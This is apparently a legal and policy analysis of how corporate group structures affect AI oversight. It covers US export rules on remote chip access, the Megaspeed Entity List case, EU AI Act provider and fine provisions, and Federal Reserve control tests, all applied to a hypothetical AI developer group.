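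### The rule on remote access to chips

For a long time, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a January 2009 BIS opinion that treated cloud computing capacity as outside the export rules. BIS confirmed that position in 2014. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips and lawfully sell time on them to a developer in Beijing.

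A new rule (RIN 0694-AK50) narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal documents.

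The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds two licence requirements for advanced chips.

| | Data-centre duty | Five-country duty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are going | A data centre anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
| What triggers the duty | The exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to or for a company that fails the headquarters test | The destination |
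| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media | Companies with a US headquarters or a US-headquartered ultimate parent, if the required reports are made |

Both duties also apply when someone re-exports the chips from one foreign country to another or transfers them within a country. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an exporter can't avoid the data-centre duty by choosing not to ask about customers. The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China, Macau or the other D:5 countries.

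BIS states the exception for American groups only for the five-country duty, not for the data-centre duty. If the example group's Services Inc. opened a data centre in Malaysia, it could receive chips there without a licence because its parent is American. But the data-centre duty would apply if the exporter knew that Services Inc. would sell a significant volume of the computing power to a Chinese developer.

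### The threshold in numbers of chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume as an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but those have half as many bits, so the result is the same.

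| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | TPP | Smallest number of chips above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 989.5 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips of the B200's generation, and five of these racks would exceed the threshold.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier AI. Running at 40% of its top speed, it would take more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply. Finishing in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. The rule therefore covers many data centres that could not train a frontier model in a useful time but could run or fine-tune one, or produce training data for it.

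Because the threshold is fixed, the number of chips needed to exceed it will keep falling as chips get faster. The rule also measures the computing power a data centre provides, not how many operations the customer performs. Using 758 H100s for an afternoon counts as the same TPP as using them all year.

### Splitting sites or customers

An operator can't avoid the threshold just by using several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds up the TPP of "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each make 400 H100s available to Chinese customers together provide 12,665,600 TPP, which is above the threshold. Without that link, each site would provide 6,332,800 TPP and the data-centre duty would not apply to either.

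Cutting the link makes it hard to train one large model across the sites, but the customer could still use each site to run copies of a finished model or to test different designs.

Splitting one customer into several companies probably doesn't avoid the threshold either. If five subsidiaries of a Chinese group each rent 200 H100s at one data centre, all five fail the headquarters test and together they have 1,000. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to the access provided at a data centre or across linked ones, which suggests that the five would be counted together. BIS's explanation of the rule is less consistent, since it refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to computing power for "an entity". If each entity were counted separately, the group could stay below the threshold by splitting its order. Reselling the computing power through a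 middleman would not work, because the rule also covers indirect access.

The more serious gap appears when a customer uses unrelated suppliers. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten cloud companies. Each company provides 11,082,400 TPP, just under the threshold, but the developer's 7,000 chips total more than nine times the threshold. Export law separately forbids transactions intended to evade the rules, but no single supplier knows the total, so someone would have to compare all ten contracts to find it.

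Morrison Foerster advises operators of several sites to consider keeping the computing power for customers that fail the headquarters test separate from the rest. If Chinese and other customers share one pool of chips, the operator may have trouble showing how much of it the Chinese customers could use.

### When a parent moves or changes

The data-centre duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing more than the threshold to customers that fail the headquarters test, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who took no part in the original purchase. A data centre that was already providing that much before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims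 about the legal status of such earlier arrangements contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s from a data centre, and a Chinese group then buys the company. The chips, contract and staff stay the same, but the customer now fails the headquarters test because its ultimate parent is in China. The data centre would probably need a licence to keep providing such a significant volume. It might not know about the sale, though, unless its contract requires customers to report a change of parent.

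Moving a company's headquarters out of China could end its licence duty. The AI start-up Manus moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. On a literal reading of the rule, if a company like Manus had no Chinese parent, the computing power it rented abroad would no longer count toward the threshold. BIS could argue that the headquarters had not really moved if the chief executive and most of the engineers were still in China. It could also add the company to the Entity List if it had grounds to consider the company a risk.

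The result is less clear when an American group moves its headquarters abroad. Suppose Parent moves to Singapore after Services Inc. has received chips in Malaysia under the exception for American groups. New shipments would need a licence. But the five-country duty applies to exports, re-exports and transfers, and moving a headquarters is not obviously any of these, so the chips already in Malaysia might stay there without a licence until somebody moves them or passes them to a different user.

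### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how much can depend on facts about ownership that outsiders cannot check. It began as part of 7Road, a Chinese gaming group, and separated in 2023. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had since bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. At $40,000 per chip, including the server, that would be 50,000 chips, or about 66 times the threshold in the new rule if they were H100s.

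US officials suspect that some of the chips Megaspeed bought went to China. Nvidia described Megaspeed in 2025 as owned and run entirely outside China. If that is right, Megaspeed passed every ownership test when it bought the chips, because it was not on the Entity List, had no known owner on the list, and was headquartered in Singapore. If it secretly had a Chinese parent, it would have failed the headquarters test, and the sales would have needed licences.

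A joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026) gives the official US timeline. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) adds the start of Singapore's inquiry and the chief executive's departure.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation into possible export violations |
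| February 2025 | Singapore begins investigating possible false declarations connected with server purchases |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |
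| 30 August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed, according to the company |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce files a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |

Megaspeed maintains that it conducted "lawful business" (The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). In December 2025 it stated that BIS, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites and found no evidence that it had illegally transferred chips, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has described the claims of diversion to China as "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Megaspeed has since opened an internal inquiry (ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026)).

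Nvidia's account deserves less weight than an independent inspector's because Nvidia sold the chips. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a complete clearance, though it may only have been acting cautiously during an investigation.

Inspectors can count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with sales records. A reliable inspection could show that nobody shipped the chips to China, but not who was using them over the internet. Renting them to a Chinese customer was also generally lawful before November 2026. Nvidia could therefore be right that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be, even if Chinese developers did most of the computing on them.

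BIS could list Megaspeed without settling who owned it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS listed the seven companies because of a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips, without asserting that any diversion happened. Each company now needs a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse.

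BIS had to name all seven companies because the Affiliates Rule was suspended. Two are Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand, and BIS lists the alias "7Road International" for both. Another is PT Megaspeed International, which BIS lists in Malaysia, although "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company. The names Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and MSFusion do not contain "Megaspeed", so an exporter searching by name for related companies could miss them.

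The seventh, Apex Enterprise Solutions, may not belong to Megaspeed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies it as a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, while Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, counts it among six firms related to Megaspeed. Both could be true if Apex was only loosely related to Megaspeed, for example as a customer or supplier. If Apex belongs to Alibaba, it already failed the headquarters test for advanced chips, and the listing extends the licence requirement to ordinary American goods.

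If the suspension ends in January, the Affiliates Rule will also restrict any foreign company in which the seven together hold at least 50%. It will not restrict whoever owns Megaspeed, because the rule covers a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parents.

Nobody has yet proved the central allegation. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Liang reported on 24 November that the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing.

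### Using these tests to audit AI developers

The Affiliates Rule gives auditors a good method for tracing ownership down from a developer's ultimate parent. In the example group, it would cover the four companies that Parent wholly owns but not Chips LLC, because Parent owns only 20% of it. Lowering the threshold to 20% would include Chips LLC, but applying that threshold at every level would soon include companies with little connection to the group. If Chips LLC owned 20% of a power company, the power company would count too, although Parent's economic share of it would be only 4%. Auditors could limit this by using a low threshold only for companies that train or host models or own the chips. They would still need another test for companies that Parent influences without owning a stake.

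The export rules' treatment of unknown owners is worth copying in audits. If there is some evidence linking a company to the developer's group, such as a lease or shared staff, an auditor could treat the company as part of the group until the developer shows that it is not. An exporter can refuse to ship if it is not told who the owners are, and an auditor needs a similar sanction, such as the right to report that the audit is incomplete.

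The rule on linked data centres would catch some split training projects, because it adds up computing power regardless of which company owns each site. It would not reliably catch the split in the example group. Research LLC finishes pretraining before Tuning LLC starts, so an employee could carry the model's weights on a disk between two unconnected sites. An auditor would have to match the saved copies of the model to discover that both sites had worked on it.

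The licensing system will also hold fewer records on American developers than on foreign ones, because the five-country duty exempts American developers' overseas data centres in exchange for reports. Those reports could help the government locate an American group's chips in Malaysia or Brazil, if they identify the site and the company that receives the chips. They would not cover chips inside the United States, because those chips are not exported, and the federal plan to collect data on large clusters there has lapsed.

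Export tests are designed to determine whether a particular buyer may receive a particular product. An exporter that finds that the buyer's ultimate parent is Chinese can apply the test without knowing which subsidiary trained a model, whose staff saw it fail or which company could pay for the damage. An auditor of an AI developer needs to know these things, and finding the parent only identifies the companies whose records might contain them.

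## Group concepts in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no single definition of a corporate group. It uses one unit to decide who owes duties for a model, and different ones for supervision, relief for small firms, and fines. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. The Act now refers to groups in more places, but still not everywhere they matter.

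| Question | Operative words | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties for a model? | A "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" | None |
| Who acts in the EU for a foreign provider? | A representative "established in the Union" | None |
| Who supervises an AI system built on a model? | "providers forming part of the same undertaking" | Added the reference to an undertaking |
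| Which small firms may use a simpler quality system? | Those without "partner enterprises or linked enterprises" | Extended the relief from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones |
| How large can a fine for an AI system be? | "if the offender is an undertaking", a share of "its" turnover | Kept these words, but added a lower cap for some mid-sized firms |
| How large can a fine for a model be? | A share of "their annual total worldwide turnover" | None |

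### Who counts as the provider

The Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark (definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*).

A parent company is easier to reach under the EU AI Act than under California's SB 53, which counts the computing power that "the person has used". In the EU, a parent can be the provider without using any computing power itself, as long as it had the model developed and markets it under its own name.

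The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the Act's definition of "provider" to projects with several participants. If company A has company B develop a model and then markets it, A is the provider. If a consortium does the same, the provider is usually its coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts. The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

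In the example group, the provider depends on contracts and branding that the group can choose.

| Arrangement | Likely provider |
|---|---|
| Research LLC has Tuning LLC finish the model, then supplies it to European customers under its own name | Research LLC |
| Parent commissions the work from both LLCs and markets the model under its own trademark | Parent |
| Services Inc. commissions the work and sells the model in Europe under its own trademark | Services Inc. |
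| Europe Ltd only resells access to a model that Services Inc. already markets in Europe | Services Inc. |

There is one way Europe Ltd could become the provider. Under the guidelines, a developer can clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU from the places where others may distribute or use its model. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A group could try to use this rule to make its European reseller responsible for the model. But if Parent owned both companies and accepted the European revenue, the group would have trouble persuading the Commission that the exclusion was genuine.

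The definition also leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers models that a group keeps for its own use. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering many internal uses, because a company can put an AI system into service "for own use", which brings the model inside that system within the Act's scope. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. If Research LLC's model writes software for Services Inc., the exemption may depend on whether a sister company is a third party, which the Act does not settle.

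### Adding up compute and modifying a model

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The total includes operations used for work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

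Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the original provider's later changes therefore never create a new model, however much compute they use. If Tuning LLC works on the provider's behalf, its operations count together with Research LLC's, for a total of twelve times the threshold.

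The guidelines have a different test for a "downstream modifier", a company that changes someone else's model. The company becomes the provider of a new model if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this should happen only in exceptional cases. Tuning LLC used half as much compute as Research LLC, so it would become a provider under this test if it were working independently.

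| Relationship between the two LLCs | How the compute counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning LLC works on the provider's behalf | 8×10^25 + 4×10^25 = 1.2×10^26 | One model and one provider |
| Tuning LLC modifies the model independently | 4×10^25 ÷ 8×10^25 = 50%, above one third | Tuning LLC becomes the provider of a new model |

The split that might put the whole group outside SB 53 therefore fails in the EU on either view. The group would need at least twelve companies to keep each one at or below 10^25 operations, and the Commission could still add their operations together if the companies were acting for one provider.

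The one-third test also has a weakness, because it measures compute, and reinforcement learning can change a model's behavior using far less compute than pretraining. If Research LLC had used 9.2×10^25 operations and Tuning LLC 2.8×10^25, the total would be the same, but Tuning LLC's compute would be about 30% of Research LLC's, too little to make an independent modifier a provider. Research LLC would still owe duties for the model it released, but perhaps nobody would owe them for Tuning LLC's changes.

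The Commission has some room to deal with such cases because the one-third threshold is only an "indicative criterion". Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the two companies share an owner and a plan, the Commission can also argue that Tuning LLC is not a downstream modifier.

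If a modifier cannot know how much compute went into an original model with systemic risk, it may instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. Tuning LLC used twelve times that much. It would also struggle to claim that it could not learn the original model's compute from a company with the same parent.

If Europe Ltd fine-tuned the finished model on customer-service transcripts using 10^22 operations, it would add less than a hundredth of 1% to the original compute. That is far below the threshold for becoming a provider of the model, although Europe Ltd could still have duties for any AI system it built with the model.

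### The authorised representative

The Act's scope provision covers foreign providers that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 54 requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before placing a model on the market. The main exception is for open-source models without systemic risk. Owning an Irish subsidiary does not make an American parent an EU company, so Parent would need a representative even if Europe Ltd were Irish.

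Europe Ltd could serve as the provider's representative, but so could an outside compliance firm. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years after the model's release, and gives them to the Commission's AI Office on request. These documents must cover the computing resources used in training, so the representative in the EU must be able to produce a compute figure that neither California nor New York requires a developer to publish.

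However, the representative does not need access to the records behind that figure, so Europe Ltd might have no way to notice if the provider left out Tuning LLC's operations. The representative must also end its mandate and tell the AI Office if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. A wholly owned subsidiary is unlikely to take these steps against its parent, so an independent representative would be a better safeguard, even if it knew less about the group.

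Taking the role would not make Europe Ltd liable for the model fines in Article 101, which apply to providers. Article 99 covers some representatives, but according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, only those appointed under Article 22, which concerns high-risk AI systems.

### Models and systems from the same group

The Act regulates AI systems, such as chatbots and recruitment tools, separately from the models inside them. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most systems. The original Act made an exception when a system and its model came from "the same provider", allowing the AI Office to supervise both.

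A group could fall outside that exception by accident. If Research LLC provided the model and Services Inc. provided a chatbot built on it, a national authority would supervise the chatbot. The Digital Omnibus fixed this from 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Article 75* shows that the AI Office's exclusive powers now also cover providers "forming part of the same undertaking". National authorities still supervise some systems, including those that banks provide and those that manage critical infrastructure.

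The new powers extend to companies in the same undertaking that use the system. If Europe Ltd's support staff use the Services Inc. chatbot, the AI Office supervises that use too. A hospital that buys the chatbot normally stays under its national authority. The AI Office also supervises any AI system that is part of a very large online platform, such as the Grok chatbot inside the social network X, even if different companies provide the system and the platform.

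The Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to order companies to explain their systems and keep records, and to appoint outside auditors. Its officials can also enter business premises in the EU "of the operator concerned". If that operator is Services Inc., which has no European offices, it is unclear whether officials could use a decision about Services Inc. to enter Europe Ltd's building. They could avoid the problem if Europe Ltd were itself under investigation.

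A recital to the Omnibus also limits the exchange of information between AI Act cases and cases under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. An authority may use information from one kind of case in the other only if the undertaking agrees. Without that agreement, the AI Office might have to request documents that another part of the Commission already holds.

### Small firms and linked enterprises

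The Act's most precise group rules concern small firms, which can get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. These rules come from a 2003 Commission recommendation that defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or assets of at most €43 million.

A company that belongs to a group must add to its own figures all those of its "linked enterprises", which are mainly companies joined to it by a majority of votes, the power to appoint most of the board, or a contractual right of dominant influence. It must also add a proportionate share of the figures of its "partner enterprises", which are companies not linked to it but where one of the two holds at least 25% of the other.

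Research LLC has no outside revenue and might have only 100 staff, but it is not an SME because it must count the figures of Parent and its sister companies, whose sales are €10 billion if a euro is worth a dollar. Parent's 20% stake alone does not make Chips LLC its partner or linked enterprise. If the stake were 30%, Parent would add 30% of Chips LLC's figures to its own.

The 2026 amendments extended several benefits to "small mid-caps". These companies have outgrown the SME limits but have fewer than 750 staff and no more than either €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. Suppose Europe Ltd has 300 staff, €200 million in turnover and €50 million in assets. An independent company of that size would qualify because its assets are below the limit, even though its turnover is not. Europe Ltd does not qualify, because its linked enterprises are far too large.

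These rules were written to stop large groups from claiming benefits meant for small firms, but they could also help an AI auditor. They use the degree of ownership to determine how much of a related company's revenue counts, and the same method could work for compute. However, the Act uses them only to decide which firms qualify for relief. For example, the simplified quality system, which concerns high-risk systems, is available only to an SME with no partner or linked enterprises.

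### The undertaking in competition law

The AI Act does not define "undertaking", but EU competition law has long used the word to mean an economic unit, which may consist of several legal entities. Three judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show the consequences of this definition.

Subsidiaries of the Dutch chemicals group Akzo Nobel took part in a cartel for choline chloride, an animal-feed additive, and the Commission fined the parent jointly with them. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009), the court held that a parent is liable if it exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary's conduct, and that the Commission may presume such influence when the parent owns all the shares. The parent can try to show that the subsidiary acted independently, but this is hard. American law has no such presumption.

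The presumption would cover Parent and its four wholly owned subsidiaries. For Chips LLC, the Commission would need evidence that Parent actually directed the company. It would also need evidence that the OpenAI Foundation, which holds 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, actually directed OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation's approval rights and the two entities' near-identical boards would be good initial evidence.

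In *Sumal v Mercedes Benz Trucks España* (2021), a Spanish company sued the Spanish subsidiary of the truck maker Daimler for about €22,000 because Daimler had joined a cartel that raised truck prices. The court held that a subsidiary can also be liable for its parent's infringement if the two belong to the same economic unit and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement. Selling trucks covered by the cartel could be such a link.

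Applied to AI, this reasoning would cover Europe Ltd, which sells the model, but not a sister company that runs a hotel. This would help European authorities collect a fine, because they can reach Europe Ltd's assets more easily than an American parent's. But the AI Act does not expressly provide for such liability, and *Sumal* concerned a claim for damages under competition law.

In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice applied the concept of an undertaking to data protection fines. Danish prosecutors accused ILVA, a furniture chain, of keeping the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. They sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned ILVA, but the first court imposed only 100,000 kroner. The Court of Justice held that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, even when only one subsidiary broke the rules.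 The group's real economic capacity also affects the actual amount, because the fine has to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

*ILVA*, decided under the data protection regulation, is the closest precedent for the AI Act. But the AI Act lacks that regulation's recital stating that "undertaking" has its competition-law meaning for the purposes of fines.

### Whether a model fine can reflect the group's turnover

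The Act sets fines for AI systems and general-purpose models in different articles. Under Article 99, the fine for breaching most duties for systems is up to €15 million "or, if the offender is an undertaking", up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For practices the Act bans, the limits are €35 million and 7%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same limits of €15 million and 3% for general-purpose models, but it refers to the turnover of "providers" and does not mention undertakings.

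In the example group, the difference depends on which company is the provider.

| Provider of the model | Its own turnover | Maximum fine on its own turnover | Maximum fine on group turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research LLC | None from outside the group | €15 million | €300 million |
| Europe Ltd | €200 million | €15 million, because 3% is only €6 million | €300 million |
| Services Inc. | €9.8 billion | €294 million | €300 million |

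If only the provider's own turnover counts, making Research LLC rather than Services Inc. the provider would cut the group's maximum fine by about 95%. The reduced maximum would equal about 13 hours of the group's revenue.

One argument for the narrow reading is that Article 99 refers to undertakings and Article 101 does not, although the same legislature wrote both. The definition of a provider also refers to a natural or legal person, and an economic unit is neither. The Omnibus strengthens the textual argument because it amended Article 75 to cover providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which suggests that a provider is smaller than an undertaking, and left Article 101 unchanged. A company facing a large penalty can also argue that the law should have made the basis for the penalty clear.

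The Commission would argue mainly from the law's purpose. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", the same standard that led the court to consider the group's economic capacity in *ILVA*. A €15 million limit would hardly deter a group with €10 billion in revenue. It would also be odd if Services Inc. risked a fine based on group turnover for a faulty chatbot, while Research LLC, which made the far more powerful model inside it, did not. The definition of a provider includes any "other body", and the Commission could argue that this is broad enough to cover several companies acting as one.

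The narrow reading fits the Act's wording better, but the broad reading makes more sense of the penalties. EU courts give considerable weight to a law's purpose, so the Commission would have a realistic chance of winning with the broad reading, but could not count on it. The Commission would be safer showing that Parent had the model developed and then marketed it, which would make Parent the provider. Competition authorities normally take a parent's turnover from its consolidated accounts. If the Commission did the same, Parent's turnover would be the group's €10 billion, and the Commission could seek a fine of up to €300 million without treating several companies as one provider.

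The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets deadlines and rights of defence for cases under Article 101 but does not resolve the issue. It refers to fining "a specific provider" and does not explain how to calculate turnover.

### Musk's companies and the fine on X

The Commission has already faced a similar question under the DSA, which allows fines of up to 6% of a provider's worldwide turnover. *Musk empire risks being targeted by EU for potential X fines* (Fortune, October 2024) reported that officials were considering whether to count the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies in a fine on X. This would have meant treating Musk as the party to fine. Tesla's sales would not have counted, because Tesla was publicly traded and Musk did not fully control it.

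In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its blue verification ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The amount did not depend on the revenue of Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). The Commission said it had considered the nature, gravity and duration of the violations and had not calculated the fine from total turnover (Eunews, 2025).

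The Commission did, however, look beyond a single company when it decided who was responsible. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU X decision reveals about how the DSA is enforced* lists the four parties to which it addressed the decision:

- X Internet Unlimited Company, X's main establishment in the EU;
- X Holdings Corp., which owned that company;
- X.AI Holdings Corp., which owned X Holdings Corp.;
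- Musk, as the majority shareholder with effective control over all three.

Under the DSA, the Commission reasoned that a provider "may consist of several legal entities" that form one economic unit. It would need to reason the same way under Article 101 of the AI Act, which, like the DSA, refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning an undertaking. But this reasoning may not apply to the AI Act, which defines "provider" as a person or body, while the DSA has no comparable definition.

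The case is also weaker support for using group turnover than for holding several companies responsible. A €120 million fine is within the DSA's 6% limit for any provider with at least €2 billion in turnover. If X's own revenue was that high, the Commission did not need to add other companies' revenue.

No court has yet upheld this reasoning. A notice on EUR-Lex describes a legal challenge to the decision, in which the applicant argues that the single-economic-entity doctrine does not apply to the DSA because legislators never provided for it. The applicant also argues that the Commission failed to show that Musk and the three companies formed one unit. If the first argument succeeds, the Commission will find it much harder to use the doctrine under Article 101.

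The decision also shows how quickly a list of responsible companies can go out of date. X.AI Holdings Corp. ceased to exist in the SpaceX merger two months later, and SpaceX, the new ultimate parent, was not among the four parties. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on transparency and data access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

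### Enforcement of the AI Act so far

The Commission has had little time to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2026 as the start of full enforcement for new models. For models on the market before August 2025, it begins in August 2027. When the Commission investigated Grok in January 2026 over risks that included the spread of illegal content, it used the DSA (European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026)).

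The procedural rules for fines took effect on 10 August 2026. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The DSA investigation that led to the fine on X took about two years, so completing an AI Act case before the end of 2026 would be surprisingly fast.

Access to models may matter to auditors sooner than fines do. Under the procedural rules, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including all the access that the provider's employees have. In a group, the engineers may work for a different company from the provider. If Parent is the provider and none of its five employees can open the model's files, matching their access would be of little use to an auditor. But employees' access is only an example of what the Commission may request, so it can ask for more. The provider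 must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" seriously impede the evaluation, so Parent could not easily excuse itself on the ground that Services Inc. runs the servers.

When the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, the same rules do require it to check whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any AI provider. An expert firm that Parent partly owned would therefore raise a conflict of interest even if Research LLC was the provider. The rules do not require the provider to list its own affiliates, although the Commission can ask for that information during an investigation.

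## Lessons from the supervision of bank holding companies

American bank regulators receive a list of the companies in each banking group every year, without having to open an investigation. They can require this list because, under the U.S. Code, no company may take control of a bank without approval from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. A company that controls a bank is called a bank holding company, and the Fed supervises it and the companies it controls as a group.

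### The control test

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 contains three tests of control, and meeting any one of them is enough. According to the Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2019), a company controls another if it:

- holds or can vote at least 25% of any class of the other's voting securities;
- controls the election of most of its directors; or
- exercises a controlling influence over its management or policies.

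The "controlling influence" test used to be hard to predict because it rested on decades of individual rulings. Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that understanding it took "a long apprenticeship in the subtle hermeneutics of Federal Reserve lore", as quoted in the National Law Review's *Will Recent Clarification of Control in Regulation Y Translate to Regulation W?*

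In 2020 the Fed replaced much of this informal guidance with graded presumptions of control. The more voting shares a company holds in another, the fewer or weaker its other links need to be for the Fed to presume that it controls that company. The table gives the main presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021). Each row adds to the ones above it.

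| Share of votes | Business dealings that suggest control | Other links that suggest control |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to under 10% | 10% of the second company's annual revenue or expenses | A quarter of its board, its chief executive, two of its senior managers, or a contractual right to restrict its major decisions |
| 10% to under 15% | 5%, or any dealings that are not on market terms | More than a quarter of a board committee that can bind the company |
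| 15% to under 25% | 2% | The chair of its board, or one senior manager |
| 25% or more | None needed | None needed |

The Fed presumes that a company controls another, whatever its share of the votes, if it holds a third of the other's total equity, has a contract to direct the other's general management, or includes the other in its consolidated accounts.

### Chips LLC and its lease

Suppose Parent also owned a bank, so that the Act applied to the example group. (The Act would bar such a parent from most commercial businesses, probably including the sale of AI models.) Parent would control its four wholly owned subsidiaries under the 25% test. Its 20% stake in Chips LLC is below that threshold, and the outside investors may choose the managers.

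If Parent's stake carries 20% of the votes in Chips LLC, the lease is enough to presume that Parent controls Chips LLC. The presumption requires dealings worth 2% of Chips LLC's revenue, which would be $10 million if Chips LLC earned $500 million a year, and Research LLC's rent provides all of Chips LLC's revenue. The lease counts even though Research LLC signed it and Parent did not, because the rule covers the dealings of a company "or any of its subsidiaries", a phrase that California's compute test lacks.

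Parent could contest the presumption. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), it may submit a description of all its relationships with Chips LLC and copies of the agreements, so it would probably end up showing the Fed the lease to argue that it doesn't amount to control. If the Fed still found a controlling influence, it could order Parent to end the relationship or apply for permission to keep it, according to the rules as posted on CustomsMobile.

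The rule also covers control held within the past two years. If Parent had owned all of Chips LLC until last year and then sold 80% of it to several investors, the Fed would presume that Parent still controlled it. The presumption would not apply if one unaffiliated buyer held at least half the votes.

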